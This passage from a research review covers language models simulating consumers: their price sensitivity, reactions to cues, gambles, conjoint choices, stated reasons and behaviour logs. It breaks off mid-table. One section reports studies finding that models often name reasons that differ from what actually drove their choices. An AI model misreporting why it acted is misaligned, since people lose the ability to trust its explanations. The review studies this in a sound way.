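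The other persona was a business traveller whose company paid for everything. Gemini's willingness to pay for the club rose to $92,562 a night, compared with $513 among human business travellers. The estimate was so large because the persona gave the model a reason to ignore price, which left the fraction's denominator near zero. In both cases the model used the persona, and its answers moved in a sensible direction but much too far.

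Examples of past choices also had strong effects. When the prompt listed three times the user had chosen the more expensive room, the value of club access rose by a factor of 6 to 10. Listing three choices of the cheaper room lowered it in all three models. Llama's weights were more believable when the prompt combined the student persona with three cheaper choices than when it used the persona alone. For example, the value of club access was $181 instead of −$190.

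### The price of an hour on the road

A different problem in Yan and colleagues' study of driving routes was that GPT-4o's value of travel time varied too little with income. Its rankings implied an average value of $7.92 an hour, within the human study's inflation-adjusted range of $6.02 to $10.56. But the value rose only from $6.74 for travellers who earned $15 an hour to $8.77 for those who earned $50.

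Economists measure this responsiveness with the income elasticity, roughly the percentage by which the value of time rises when income rises by 1 percent. Yan and colleagues estimated elasticities between 0.16 and 0.27 across six versions of the experiment, so doubling a traveller's income would raise the value of time by only 12 to 20 percent. Human elasticities are significantly higher and depend on the purpose of the trip, whereas GPT-4o's were similar for business, commuting and leisure trips.

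GPT-4o was given each traveller's wage but put too little weight on it. The hotel personas had the opposite effect. One possible reason is that the personas stated what the user wanted, whereas the model has to infer from a wage how much someone minds paying a toll.

The plausible average also depended on the prices on offer. Yan and colleagues kept the travel times fixed and raised the tolls, so each hour saved cost more. According to their regressions, a simulated woman in her twenties with a degree and a wage of $25 an hour, on a business trip, valued an hour at about $8 with the original tolls and about $43 with the highest ones. People's estimated values also rise when researchers offer more expensive trade-offs, so some increase is realistic, but a stable preference would not grow fivefold with the tolls. GPT-4o may partly have been choosing a reasonable compromise among the 13 routes,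 whatever they cost.

### Treats and staples

Salience theory holds that people give extra weight to attributes, such as price or quality, that stand out among the options. Suppose a standard jam costs 3 and a fancy one 6, so that the price stands out. If a shop adds 10 to both prices, the fancy jam still costs 3 more, but that is now a difference of 23 percent instead of 100 percent. The theory predicts that shoppers will then give price less weight and become more likely to buy the fancy jam.

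A newer version of the theory adds the setting in which people choose. Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, write the value of a product as

value = α_Q × quality − α_P × price,

where α_Q and α_P are the attention a shopper gives to quality and price. The shopper first decides what kind of purchase this is, based on similar ones in the past. In a farm shop, jam seems like a treat, so α_Q is larger than α_P. In a convenience store it seems like a staple, and price gets more attention.

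In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 invented five versions each of 100 products, with rising prices and better descriptions, and GPT 5.4 scored the quality of each version. Twelve models then chose between a standard version and a premium one. Before the question, the models read a cue, for example that the shopper had just earned a small reward and this felt like a reasonable treat, or that this was an ordinary purchase with no special reason. Other cues concerned gift cards, the layout of a shop's website, and whether the shopper was upgrading or replacing something. Further trials raised the premium price or slightly changed the quality, for a total of about 140,000 trials.

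Every model chose the premium product more often after a treat cue than after a staple cue, and the average model did so more than twice as often. The effect runs in the same direction in people. According to the theory, it occurs because treat cues make shoppers less sensitive to price and more sensitive to quality. Sun and colleagues could measure both sensitivities in ten of the models, and both moved in the predicted direction in only 26 percent of the combinations of model and cue. Both moved the wrong way in 12 percent, and only one moved as predicted in the remaining 62 percent.

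Random guessing would get both directions right 25 percent of the time, so 26 percent is a poor result. The estimates were precise, so the models responded to the cues in definite ways, but their responses varied across models and cues.

A model can make the right choice for the wrong reason. Suppose a fancy jam's extra quality adds 1.5 to its utility, it costs 2 more than the standard jam, and each unit of price subtracts 1. The fancy jam is 0.5 behind, and the shopper buys it with probability 0.38. A treat cue could halve the weight of price or add 1 to the fancy jam's utility. Either change puts the fancy jam 0.5 ahead and raises the probability to 0.62. If the shop then doubles the price difference to 4, the probability falls to 0.38 with the halved price weight, but to 0.18 with the added constant. A company that tested only the original price could not tell which change had occurred,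 and might badly misjudge the effect of a price rise.

These results also suggest that price and quality don't always decide a model's choice. As expected, every model chose the premium product less often as its price rose and more often as its quality improved. But a sentence that changed neither price nor quality also shifted choices a great deal. Without any cue, the models chose the premium product at a rate much closer to the rate after treat cues than to the rate after staple cues, so they did not default to the cheaper option. When the prompt described eight earlier shopping trips, the models chose the premium product 49 percent of the time if all eight were for staples and 74 percent if all were for treats.

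More capable models were not reliably less sensitive to the cues. The cues affected the largest Gemma model about three times as strongly as the smallest. Letting four Qwen models reason before answering did not reduce the effect either. Reasoning produced the predicted change in both sensitivities in all four models only when the cue was close to an explicit instruction to consider how the product would improve the user's experience.

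Sun and colleagues ran no human experiment of their own, so the human pattern comes from the theory and from older studies with different questions. Shleifer also helped develop the theory. If the theory describes people poorly, the 26 percent is a weaker measure of how far the models are from them.

### Gambles and what other people prefer

Choices between gambles are a purer test, because gambles differ only in their probabilities and payoffs. In 2024, Liu and colleagues found that GPT-4o predicts people will follow expected value, and their comparison of models suggested that the problem would get worse. With step-by-step reasoning, predictions correlated with the higher expected value at 0.57 for the smallest Llama model, 0.80 for a larger one and over 0.93 for two versions of GPT-4. No model's predictions correlated above 0.64 with what people chose.

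Newer models follow expected value closely when they choose for themselves. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* compared 20 models with 360 people. The choices of the reasoning models GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had correlations of 0.86 or more with expected value, compared with 0.14 for people. Among the leading models, Claude Haiku 4.5 was the most like people, with a correlation of 0.42. The contrast is larger than it would be for gambles in general, because the experiment used variations on just three pairs of gambles, chosen to bring out people's departures from expected value. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) also found that models which reason before answering maximise expected gains by default.

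*The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) offered models a choice between a gamble and a sure amount, and its results also show how strict the rule has become.

| Model | Took the gamble when it was worth more | Took the gamble when it was worth less |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 83% | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97% | 6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 99% | 3% |

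A simulator that applied GPT-5.2's rule to everyone would give cautious people and gamblers the same answer. But these newer experiments mostly recorded the models' own choices, and a model might answer differently if prompted to imitate a cautious person.

Models also give up some expected value when told what people in general prefer. In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) told GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 about two invented currencies of equal value, Tenits and Tanas. The prompt also said that people had chosen 11 Tenits over 12 Tanas, and gave similar examples. Half the runs swapped the currency names. The models then stated their own preference between a lottery with equal chances of paying 10 Tenits or 10 Tanas and a sure amount in one currency.

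When the sure amount was 10, people's reported preference determined the choice in 37.5 percent of runs, with the model taking the sure amount in the popular currency but not in the other. When the sure amount was 5, half the lottery's value, this fell to 17 percent. The models therefore weighed popularity against money, and popularity sometimes outweighed it.

In a second experiment, people had reportedly chosen 28 Tenits over 26 Tanas. This revealed no preference between the currencies, since anyone would choose the larger amount if the two were worth the same. The effect was still about as strong as before, and GPT-4o's written answers always described the choices as showing a liking for Tenits. In a third experiment, the prompt described a made-up study in which people had either avoided or accepted bets with possible losses. The models copied whichever behaviour was described, to the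 same degree whether the study had 43 participants or 10,583.

So a general statement about people can become a generic factor, even when it is irrelevant or based on little evidence. This could be a problem for simulations whose prompts include market research or survey averages. Yechiam and Tarabeih did not describe an individual who preferred the less popular currency, so their results don't show whether a model would follow that person's preference or the majority's. Both models are also old by late 2026.

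### What else changes with the price

An experiment can show that a price change caused a change in choices only if nothing else changed with the price. Random assignment meets this condition with human participants, because a shopper's income and past purchases do not depend on the price the researcher shows. A simulated shopper is described only by the prompt, and the model may fill in missing details, such as income, differently at each price.

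In *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, Gui and Toubia (2025) gave GPT-4o mini prices for 40 grocery products, ranging from zero to twice the normal price, and had it fill in blanks about the situation. When a product's price was higher, the model also gave higher figures for what the shopper had paid last time and for what a competing product cost. These are good guesses about real shops, where such prices rise together. But they ruin the experiment, because the product's price is no longer the only thing that changes.

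As a result, simulated purchases first increased and then fell as the price rose, even excluding the case where the product was free, whereas purchases among about 1,000 real people simply fell. Adding demographic details to the prompt helped but did not solve the problem. Describing everything else in the scene creates another problem, because the model then gives weight to details, such as a rival's price, that a real shopper might not think about.

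Conjoint experiments are less exposed to this because the prompt states both options in full. The model can still infer things the prompt leaves out from a price. When Reusens and colleagues combined the business traveller with three expensive past choices, Gemini's choices implied that it preferred higher prices. They attribute this to Gemini treating a high price as a sign of comfort. People do this too, but a price weight that includes such guesses will predict human behaviour only if people make the same guesses.

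### Average weights and individual choices

Each version of the hotel experiment used one model and one prompt for all 240 pairs, so it yields one set of weights, which researchers can compare only with human averages. To test how well a simulation matches a particular person, researchers need data on the choices that both make from the same options.

Hung, Midha and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences*, had such data. They repeated six published conjoint studies from political science, on subjects such as immigration, housing and climate agreements. Five models received each original participant's demographic details and chose between the same profiles that the participant had seen. (For the housing study, the record of who saw which pairs was incomplete.)

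The easiest test compared how often each level of an attribute appeared in the profiles chosen by people and by the models. Every model passed it in every study, but the test is too lenient for this to mean much. If an attribute has two equally common levels and 80 percent of the profiles people chose had one of them, a simulator choosing at random would pick that level 50 percent of the time. The distance between these results is 0.23 on the measure that Hung and colleagues used, and anything below 0.3 counts as a match.

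A better test is whether the models reproduce the effect of each attribute. Political scientists measure this as how much changing the attribute changes the chance that people choose a profile, averaged over all the other attributes. The models usually got the direction of these effects right, for instance whether a qualification makes people more or less likely to accept an immigrant. In the immigration and climate agreement studies, the models' effects also closely followed the human pattern across attributes. The models were less accurate about the size of the effects. Their typical error was often more than 5 percentage points, which is as large as the median effect in 15 well-known human experiments. They had even more trouble reproducing differences between subgroups.

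Conjoint experiments are mainly meant to show how people trade attributes off against each other, and the models often got these trade-offs wrong. In the immigration, housing and climate agreement studies, each model's choices of full profiles differed from people's by more than chance would explain. A model can correctly predict that people prefer skilled immigrants, and which countries of origin they favour, but be wrong about how much skill makes up for an unpopular country of origin.

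No model reached the required score of 0.7 for predicting individual participants' choices in any study where Hung and colleagues could test this. The failure has at least two possible causes other than the models misusing the information they were given. The personas contained only demographics, so they left out most of what sets one participant apart. Participants also didn't repeat their choices, so nobody knows whether their own second answers would have matched their first ones well enough to reach 0.7. Hung and colleagues chose affordable models, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and stronger ones might do better. But the published results may have been in the models' training data, which would have made the averages easier to reproduce.

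Richer personas might recover an individual's weights. In *Your Reviews Replicate You*, Xuan, Hwang and Lee (2026) built twins of 200 active users of a Reddit forum about computer monitors, each with access to up to 1,000 of the user's posts and comments. They tested the twins on 163 posts in which a user compared two features, such as two types of screen, and said which was better. Each twin had to predict the preference using only what its user had written earlier. They report an accuracy of 87.73 percent, but also 149 correct answers out of 163, which would be 91 percent.

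Either figure is high, and one twin correctly predicted that its user would choose a lower resolution over 4K. But Xuan and colleagues compare the result only with random guessing. If most forum users prefer the same type of screen, a simulator that picked the general favourites could also score well. The users also chose what to compare, and had probably written about the same features before.

Each twin then took a conjoint test with 16 pairs of monitors. Screen type and resolution mattered most in the twins' choices, and the twins preferred 4K to the higher 8K resolution. The test left out price, so it cannot estimate willingness to pay. Xuan and colleagues also pooled all 3,200 choices into one set of weights instead of estimating each twin's own. The 200 users never took the test themselves, so the results cannot show whether any twin trades screen size against resolution as its user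 would.

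## The reasons simulated people give

A company that wants to know why customers turn down a product can estimate attribute weights from a long series of simulated choices, or it can ask the simulated customers. Asking is quicker, and the answers suggest what to change. If two people both rate a sunscreen 2 out of 5, one may want a lower price and the other better evidence that it works. If a simulation predicts the rating correctly but gives the wrong reason for it, the company will fix the wrong problem.

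### Turning explanations into numbers

Pandey and Jajoo compared simulated and human reasons using a survey of 94 Indian women aged 22 to 40 who had recently bought sunscreen. Each woman read about three products: SunVeda, based on traditional Ayurvedic medicine, for 499 rupees; Dr. Anita, a dermatologist's formula, for 699; and Hae, a Korean brand, for 1,299. She rated how likely she was to buy each one on a scale from 1 to 5, then wrote down her reasons. This produced 282 ratings with explanations.

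Language models then coded each explanation as a reason state, a list of seven numbers for price, trust in the proof, natural ingredients, premium or Korean appeal, fit with Indian skin and climate, feel in daily use, and safety. Each number is +1 if the reason supports buying, −1 if it blocks buying and 0 if it plays no part. For example, a complaint that a sunscreen costs too much for everyday use makes price −1. The coding models were not given the ratings and were instructed not to count a reason just because the product description mentioned it.

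To test whether the reason states contained useful information, the researchers used ridge regression to predict the ratings of women whose data had not been used to fit the model. Predictions based only on the product, the woman's background and her sunscreen habits were off by 0.863 points on average. Adding the reason states reduced the error to 0.625.

That improvement is weaker evidence for the seven kinds of reason than it looks. The women explained their ratings after giving them, so the explanations partly repeat the ratings. A simpler regression that counted only favourable and unfavourable remarks had an error of 0.593, so most of the improvement apparently came from knowing whether a woman praised or criticised the product.

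Pandey and Jajoo then put simulated reasons into the same regression. In the basic simulation, the open model Gemma 4 answered as an invented woman from the same age group and size of city as the respondent, and its prompt described the sunscreen habits of similar respondents. Another version of the simulation generated sceptical, balanced and enthusiastic replies for each respondent and combined them. Its prompt also included what the respondent had written about the other two products.

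| Reasons entered into the regression | Average error in predicted rating |
|---|---|
| The respondent's own | 0.625 |
| None | 0.918 |
| Human reasons shuffled between answers | 1.001 |
| Simulated, three moods combined | 1.013 |
| Simulated, basic version | 1.140 |

(The error with no reasons is higher here than the earlier 0.863 because this regression had learned to rely on them.)

The predictions were worse with the simulated reasons than with no reasons, and the simulated reasons were no more useful than another person's. Estimating the rating directly from the three-mood replies worked better, with an error of 0.867, but this only matched the error of the regression that used no explanations.

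In a stricter test, a model from the GPT-5 family received each respondent's actual survey details and predicted the reason state directly. On 30 deliberately difficult cases, the error was 2.276 with the model's reasons, 1.760 with no reasons, and 1.278 with the respondent's own reasons.

### Selling points mistaken for personal reasons

One respondent doubted that plant-based ingredients could protect her well enough. SunVeda's description advertised turmeric and other botanicals, and a formula for Indian skin. A model that takes its reasons from such a description may code them like this:

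| Reason | Respondent | Simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the proof | −1 | 0 |
| Natural ingredients | −1 | +1 |
| Fit with Indian skin and climate | 0 | +1 |
| The other four | 0 | 0 |

The respondent gives two objections to the product, but the simulation gives two reasons to buy it. Both mention natural ingredients, so a score that only checked for shared topics would give the simulation some credit, even though it treats the respondent's objection as a selling point. A company that relied on the simulation might emphasise plant ingredients on the label, although this customer wanted proof of protection.

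Missing information explains part of the failure. The basic simulation had almost no information about each woman, and even conventional models trained on other respondents' reasons were only modestly successful at predicting most kinds of reason from the survey data. But missing information alone would not make a simulation much better at finding reasons for buying than reasons against. The basic version recovered 56 percent of respondents' reasons for buying and 23 percent of their reasons against. The three-mood version recovered 73 and 44 percent, and the GPT-5-family model recovered 91 and 39 percent on its difficult cases. Every respondent's prompt contains the selling points, so a model that copies them is applying generic factors. For people who dislike the product, it will often present as a reason to buy something they consider a reason not to.

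The simulations also gave too many reasons, and fewer than a quarter of them appeared in the respondent's own explanation. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) found a similar pattern in a survey about how drone operators should handle personal data. Answers written by language models typically covered four themes, whereas people's covered one. Yet the model-written answers were more alike, with an average similarity in meaning of 0.535, compared with 0.347 for people's. About 30 percent of people asked for their data to be deleted, but only 11 percent of the model-written answers did. Someone who cares about one thing tends to write about it, while a model covers most of what a reasonable person might mention. However, these models were not simulating particular people, so the result concerns their default style.

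### Praise that would fit any design

*Distorted Perspectives of LLM-Simulated Preferences*, the study mentioned at the start of this report, found that simulated people also gave generic reasons when choosing between designs. It uses 29 tests that different organisations had run on UXtweak, a platform for testing websites and apps. In 78 tasks, 2,073 people chose between designs, and many were asked follow-up questions about their choices. GPT-4.1 received the same images and questions. In the main version, the prompt described the whole audience, including its mix of ages and personalities, and the model wrote answers for 20 people at a time.

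The most popular design was the same for simulated and real people in 53 percent of tasks, and in 65 percent with the newer GPT-5.2. Simulated people gave different reasons from real people even where their choices agreed. Real people often pointed to a specific difference between the designs, such as whether an element was on the left or the right. They also wrote about their feelings, wording they found unfamiliar, and personal dislikes such as not wanting to share certain information.

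GPT's answers relied more on qualities such as clarity, which almost any design could have. Many combined a generic compliment with an unrelated generic complaint, as in "Visibility is great, but makes me hesitant to recommend". This mix makes an answer look balanced but gives a designer nothing to change. No answer expressed open dislike of all the options.

Human participants made general remarks too. The paper bases the patterns it describes on the researchers' reading of the answers, not on counts. All three researchers are affiliated with the research arm of UXtweak, a platform that recruits real participants. However, a computer measure of similarity in meaning supports their reading. Simulated answers scored about 0.7 against human ones, while different versions of the simulation scored about 0.9 against the main version.

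Giving the simulated people personal details barely brought their choices closer to real ones. Simulated and real choices differed significantly in 44 percent of tasks with the details and 46 percent without them. But the details described a test's audience rather than individual people. Where a test had no target group, the researchers used the ages, education and personalities of the general population, which gave the model little to use.

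### How well people know their own reasons

People's explanations are an imperfect standard because people can be wrong about why they chose something. *Stranger than Fiction* describes an experiment in which Richard Nisbett and Tim Wilson asked people to choose from four identical pairs of stockings. Participants tended to take the pair furthest to the right but gave other reasons for their choice. In an experiment described in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, people chose the more attractive of two faces, and the researcher sometimes secretly swapped the photographs. Participants noticed only 13 percent of the swaps, and mostly went on to explain a choice they had not made.

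People report what influenced their choices much more accurately when the options differ in clear ways. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) asked Americans to make 100 choices between homes or films that differed in nine attributes, then report how much each attribute had mattered. On average, the reported weights correlated with the weights fitted to the choices at 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes, and at 0.57 in a study of films. Other people who saw all the choices and earned money for accuracy estimated the weights less accurately. The participants therefore seem to have known something about their decisions that they could not have learned from their choices alone.

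The sunscreens differed clearly in price and ingredients, so the women's explanations probably resemble the reports about homes more than those about stockings. But people have more opportunity to invent a reason when there is a long gap between a choice and its explanation. *OPeRA* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) shortened that gap with a browser plug-in that occasionally asked Amazon shoppers why they had just clicked on something. The plug-in collected 604 explanations, which researchers could compare with simulated reasons for the same clicks.

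### Whether a model's reason matches its choice

A simulated customer's explanation could differ from the real customer's because the model chose for different reasons or because it described its reasons badly. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, tested how well models describe their reasons. They had four models, each with and without reasoning, choose between two drugs, two policies or two pieces of software. Each option had four attributes, such as a drug's efficacy and safety, rated low, medium or high, and neither option was better on all four. The model named its choice and the one attribute that had mattered most.

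The researchers then fitted a logit model to each language model's choices:

ln[P(A) / P(B)] = β₀ + Σ*ⱼ* β*ⱼ*d*ⱼ*

Here d*ⱼ* is the number of levels by which option A is ahead of option B on attribute *j*, β*ⱼ* is that attribute's weight, and β₀ captures any general tendency to pick A. The product β*ⱼ*d*ⱼ* is the attribute's contribution to the choice, and the inferred driver is the attribute that contributes most to the winning option.

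Suppose the weights are 1.0 for efficacy, 0.7 for safety and 0.4 for ease of adherence. Drug A is two levels better on safety and one level better on ease of adherence, and drug B is one level better on efficacy. Safety adds 1.4 to A's score and ease of adherence adds 0.4, while efficacy adds 1.0 to B's. With β₀ at zero, A is ahead by 0.8, so the probability of choosing A is 0.69. The inferred driver is safety, even though efficacy has the largest weight. If the model chooses A and names ease of adherence as its reason, it has named a real advantage of A but not the main one.

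The fitted models predicted 80.4 percent of choices on new problems, compared with 69.2 percent for a rule that gave every attribute equal weight. The language models' choices therefore followed fairly stable priorities. But the attribute the language models named matched the attribute inferred to have driven the choice in only 61.0 percent of cases. Asking the same models to score each attribute separately, in a new conversation, gave almost the same result, 61.3 percent.

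The 61 percent partly reflects the scoring method. When the fitted model predicted the wrong choice, its inferred driver favoured the option that the language model had rejected, so even an accurate explanation could not have matched. Close contests also make it hard to identify a single driver. When Freedman and Toni based the driver on the actual choice, the stated reason disagreed with it in 42 percent of the closest quarter of cases and 11 percent of the clearest quarter. Some matches, however, were probably luck. The chosen option was better on at most three attributes, so naming one of them at random would often produce a match.

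Removing attributes from the prompt is a more direct test. In 314 cases where the stated and inferred drivers differed, removing the inferred one changed the choice 59.2 percent of the time, compared with 36.0 percent for the stated one. Some of these changes would have happened anyway, since two answers to the same problem differed about 27 percent of the time across repeated runs and changes in presentation. The comparison still suggests that drivers inferred from the models' choices are more accurate than the ones the models state.

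These models chose for themselves, without personas. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) comes closer to simulating individuals. The researchers trained a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters to choose as 100 fictitious characters, such as Gregor Samsa buying a washing machine. Each character had randomly generated weights for five attributes. The training data contained only choices, so the model had to learn the weights from them. The researchers then asked the model to state each character's weights in separate conversations.

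| Average correlation | After 1,000 training steps | After 3,000 training steps |
|---|---|---|
| Weights behind the model's choices with the character's true weights | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| Weights the model stated with the weights behind its choices | 0.25 | 0.83 |

After 1,000 training steps, the model already chose differently for each character, and largely as that character should, but its explanations showed little sign of what it had learned. Two smaller models also chose accurately, yet ended up with stated weights somewhat opposite to those behind their choices. When the researchers let the 32-billion-parameter model reason before answering, its stated weights stayed comparatively accurate throughout training, so the mismatch may be smaller in simulations that use reasoning.

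Stated reasons also have some value. In an earlier experiment of the same kind, *Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-4o's stated weights correlated at 0.54 with those behind its choices. For new characters, whose tastes it had to guess, the correlation was 0.46, rising to 0.71 after the model was trained to report weights accurately. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) points out that accurate reports may come from stored facts about the model's preferences rather than from observing the decision as it happens. This distinction matters less to a market researcher, who mainly needs the report to be correct.

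Statements of general principle are even less closely tied to particular choices. In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) asked models broad questions, such as whether people put looks before money when choosing a partner, and then had them choose between two described partners. Small changes to the scenario often reversed the preference the models had stated. Some of these reversals are not real contradictions, because a belief about people in general does not determine what one character would choose.

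Generic explanations therefore do not prove that a model's decisions are generic. A model can weigh factors as a particular person would and still explain the choice with reasons that would suit anybody. It can also give personal reasons for a generic choice, so a method that makes explanations more personal, through the prompt or through training, may leave the choices unchanged. Deleting a preference from the persona is still a better test of whether that preference affects the choice than reading the explanation.

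In the design study, the simulated people became nearly unanimous when each prompt described one participant instead of the whole audience. On a scale where 0 means that everyone picks the same design and 1 means an even split, their choices averaged 0.28, compared with 0.86 for real people. These choices are more direct evidence of generic decisions than any remark about clarity. But best guesses about each participant's choice would also be nearly unanimous if the personal details revealed nothing about taste in design.

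## Simulated customers compared with records of real behaviour

In the studies described so far, people gave answers because a researcher had asked for them. Customers spend most of their time ignoring things. They scroll past videos, skip adverts and leave sites without buying. Logs, the records that apps and shops keep of what each customer did, include this behaviour. When Wang and colleagues recorded Amazon shoppers for *OPeRA*, only 6.4 percent of clicks were purchases, while 20.8 percent were on reviews. Logs also record choices that cost people real money and that they made without an interviewer to impress.

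A site's logs record what people do, which depends only partly on their tastes. For example, a video may play to the end because the viewer loved it or because they left the room. *Principled Synthetic Data Enables the First Scaling Laws for LLMs in Recommendation* (2026) lists other distortions. People can react only to what a site shows them, so someone who loves jazz but gets only pop recommendations will seem to have no interest in jazz. Clicks can fall by more than half between the first and fifth places in a list, even when the items are equally relevant. Sites also recommend popular items more often, which brings those items more clicks. A simulator that merely favours popular items may therefore look accurate when researchers test it on a site's logs.

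### Two hundred users of a video app

In *Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation* (2026), Chen, Xu and colleagues built a test called OmniBehavior from the logs of Kuaishou, a Chinese video app with over 400 million daily users. They chose 200 users to represent different patterns of behaviour and took three months of each person's activity across videos, live streams, adverts, shopping and searches. They also traced the events that led up to 180 purchases and similar decisions. More than 60 percent of these decisions depended on something that happened over three days earlier, and 82 percent involved more than one part of the app. A survey question about a single product would leave out most of this context.

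In each of 6,000 tasks, a model receives a user's profile, earlier actions and a description of what is now on the screen. It then predicts whether the user likes a video or buys a product, how long they watch, or what they write to customer service.

Ordinary accuracy is useless for the yes-or-no actions. If someone likes 9 of 100 videos, a simulator that always predicts "no" is right 91 percent of the time. Chen and colleagues therefore use the F1 score:

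F1 = 2 × correctly predicted actions / (predicted actions + real actions)

Always predicting "no" scores 0, and always predicting "yes" scores 18/109, or about 16.5 percent. The table gives scores out of 100. The scores for watching time and messages use other measures, and a Claude model judged the messages.

| | Actions on videos | Watching time | Shopping actions | Customer-service messages | Overall |
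|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 50.2 | 68.8 | 41.5 | 74.6 | 56.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 33.1 | 64.2 | 30.0 | 57.2 | 44.6 |
| GLM-4.7 | 26.9 | 64.4 | 32.9 | 55.3 | 41.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 31.5 | 65.0 | 29.3 | 46.3 | 39.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.3 | 62.4 | 19.2 | 45.7 | 32.1 |

The annotators were three engineering graduates who could search the same records, but they did only 100 tasks from each part of the app. The models predicted watching time almost as well as the annotators did, but were much worse at predicting likes and purchases. On videos, Qwen3-235B did only slightly better than a rule that predicts everyone will like everything. As of late 2026, all these models are about a year old.

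The models did use the information they were given about each person. Chen and colleagues removed the user's history from the prompt, or replaced it with another user's, and measured how often a model ranked a real action above a non-action. Guessing would score 50 percent. Qwen3-235B scored 67 percent with the user's own history, 52 percent with none and 49 percent with another user's. Its predictive ability therefore came almost entirely from the user's history, and the profile added very little. For users with very long histories, however, expanding the prompt from 16,000 to 128,000 tokens did not consistently improve the predictions.

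Grocery shopping is easier to simulate, because households tend to buy the same things again. *Seeing Like a Shopper* (2026) gave simulated shoppers personas based on 39 weeks of purchases by 150 real households, then compared their baskets with what the households bought in the next 14 weeks. The simulated baskets matched the categories of a real trip about as often as a copy of one of the household's earlier baskets did. The personas evidently captured the household's habits, but by this measure the language model added nothing to them.

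Predicting each step of a shopping session is far harder. *Can LLM Agents Simulate Multi-Turn Human Behavior?* (2026) used 31,865 online sessions. Prompted models reproduced 11.86 percent of customers' actions, and a small model trained on logs of such sessions reproduced 17.26 percent.

### Too eager to act

Kuaishou users liked, shared or bought in fewer than 10 percent of the cases where they could have, although an appendix gives 7 to 15 percent, depending on the part of the app. Chen and colleagues report that models such as Qwen3-235B and Gemini 3 Flash overestimated this engagement by 40 to 60 percent, but it is unclear whether they mean percentage points or a proportion of the true rate. If the true rate were 9 percent, the models' estimate would be at least 49 percent in the first case and 13 or 14 percent in the second, so the direction of the error is more certain than its size.

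They describe the simulated user as a "positive average person", but people on Kuaishou usually don't respond to a video. Mode collapse should therefore make a simulator too passive. With γ = 2 in the formula for typicality bias, a 9 percent chance of a like would shrink to about 1 percent. Other theories fit the overestimate better. People write about the products they bought and the videos they loved, and hardly ever about the hundreds they scrolled past, so inaction may be rare in training text. Post-training also rewards models for being responsive. Asking whether someone will like a video may contribute too, by drawing attention to that possibility.

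The simulated users also resembled one another. For each user, Chen and colleagues calculated 19 rates, such as the share of videos the user liked or shared. They then divided the distance between different parts of one user's record by the distance between users. Suppose one person likes 2 percent of videos in one month and 4 percent in the next, while another likes 12 and then 10 percent. Each person's two months differ by 2 points, and the two people differ by 8 on average, so the ratio is 0.25. At a ratio of 1, one could not tell from these rates whether two stretches of behaviour came from the same user. The ratio was about 0.29 for the real users and between 0.7 and 0.87 for the simulated ones.

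A high ratio can mean that users are too similar or that each user is too erratic. Rates based on few events fluctuate more, so the comparison is fair only if the real and simulated rates are based on similar numbers of events. Still, every model's ratio was well above the human one.

Simulated customers were also too polite. Real customers contacting customer service often used words such as "refund", "fake", "broken" and "hurry up", while simulated ones tended to use "could you", "please" and "may I ask". According to *OmniSimulator* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026), Qwen3 models scored about the same on this benchmark whether or not they reasoned before answering, and their reasoning often consisted of generic justifications.

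### Conversations that ended without a sale

A simulation that overstates customers' eagerness is especially misleading for a company that wants to test a sales pitch. In *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away*, Liang Chen (2026) used 2,790 conversations between an AI sales agent and parents who were considering a Chinese matchmaking service for their adult children. The parent paid in 793 of these conversations.

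A model received the parent's profile and the real conversation up to some point, then wrote the parent's next message. Another model scored the real and simulated messages as resisting (0), exploring (1), engaging (2), considering (3) or deciding to buy (4). Both messages followed the same conversation, so differences in what the agent had said could not explain the result.

Simulated messages were on average only 0.09 steps too keen for parents who eventually paid, but 0.40 steps too keen for those who never paid. Real non-buyers were resisting in 25.1 percent of their messages and considering in 21.9 percent. In the simulation, these figures were 13.5 and 40.1 percent. For example, where a real parent wrote "Busy", the simulated one asked "How much?" Although simulated non-buyers showed more interest than real ones, they were no more likely to decide to buy.

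Telling the model that it could be uninterested or impatient reduced the overall bias from +0.24 to −0.04. Simulated non-buyers were now 0.10 steps too keen and simulated buyers 0.19 steps too reluctant, so the gap between the two groups hardly changed. Liang Chen concludes that the model had learned to act uninterested but could not identify which customers to portray that way.

That conclusion is too strong, because even a perfect simulator would show this kind of gap. Suppose two conversations are identical until one parent writes "no need" and leaves, while the other asks about the price and later pays. A simulator that has seen only the shared part must predict the same mix of replies for both. On average, those replies will seem too interested for the parent who left and not interested enough for the one who paid. The version allowed to lose interest shows this pattern, and nobody has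 measured how much of its gap a better simulator could remove.

The overall bias without that permission and the response to sales tactics are stronger evidence. After a pitch, 45 percent of real parents' messages showed them considering the purchase, compared with 75 percent of simulated parents' messages. After a neutral question, the figures were 3.5 and 4.7 percent. A company that trained a sales agent on these simulated parents would teach it to pitch too often.

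Simulated users of recommender systems also accept recommendations more readily than real people do. *Prompt Optimization for User Simulation in Conversational Recommender Systems* (Nair, Wu and Wang, 2026) cites earlier work in which simulated users accepted most film recommendations whatever their stated preferences, while real people rejected nearly half.

### When an active user stops being choosy

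Simulated users of recommender systems often have separate settings for taste and activity. Taste determines what they like, and activity is meant to determine only how long they browse. *A Behavioral Trait Leaks into Preferences* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the two stay separate. It used two existing simulators, Agent4Rec and SimUSER, both running on GPT-4o mini, with films from MovieLens and CDs from Amazon.

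Each simulated user saw 20 items on five pages, with the most suitable first. After each page, the user chose items and decided whether to continue. Kim and colleagues then switched inactive users to high activity but left their tastes and the items on each page unchanged. The arrows in the table show the results for films.

| Items that suited the user | Simulator | Pages viewed | Satisfaction score |
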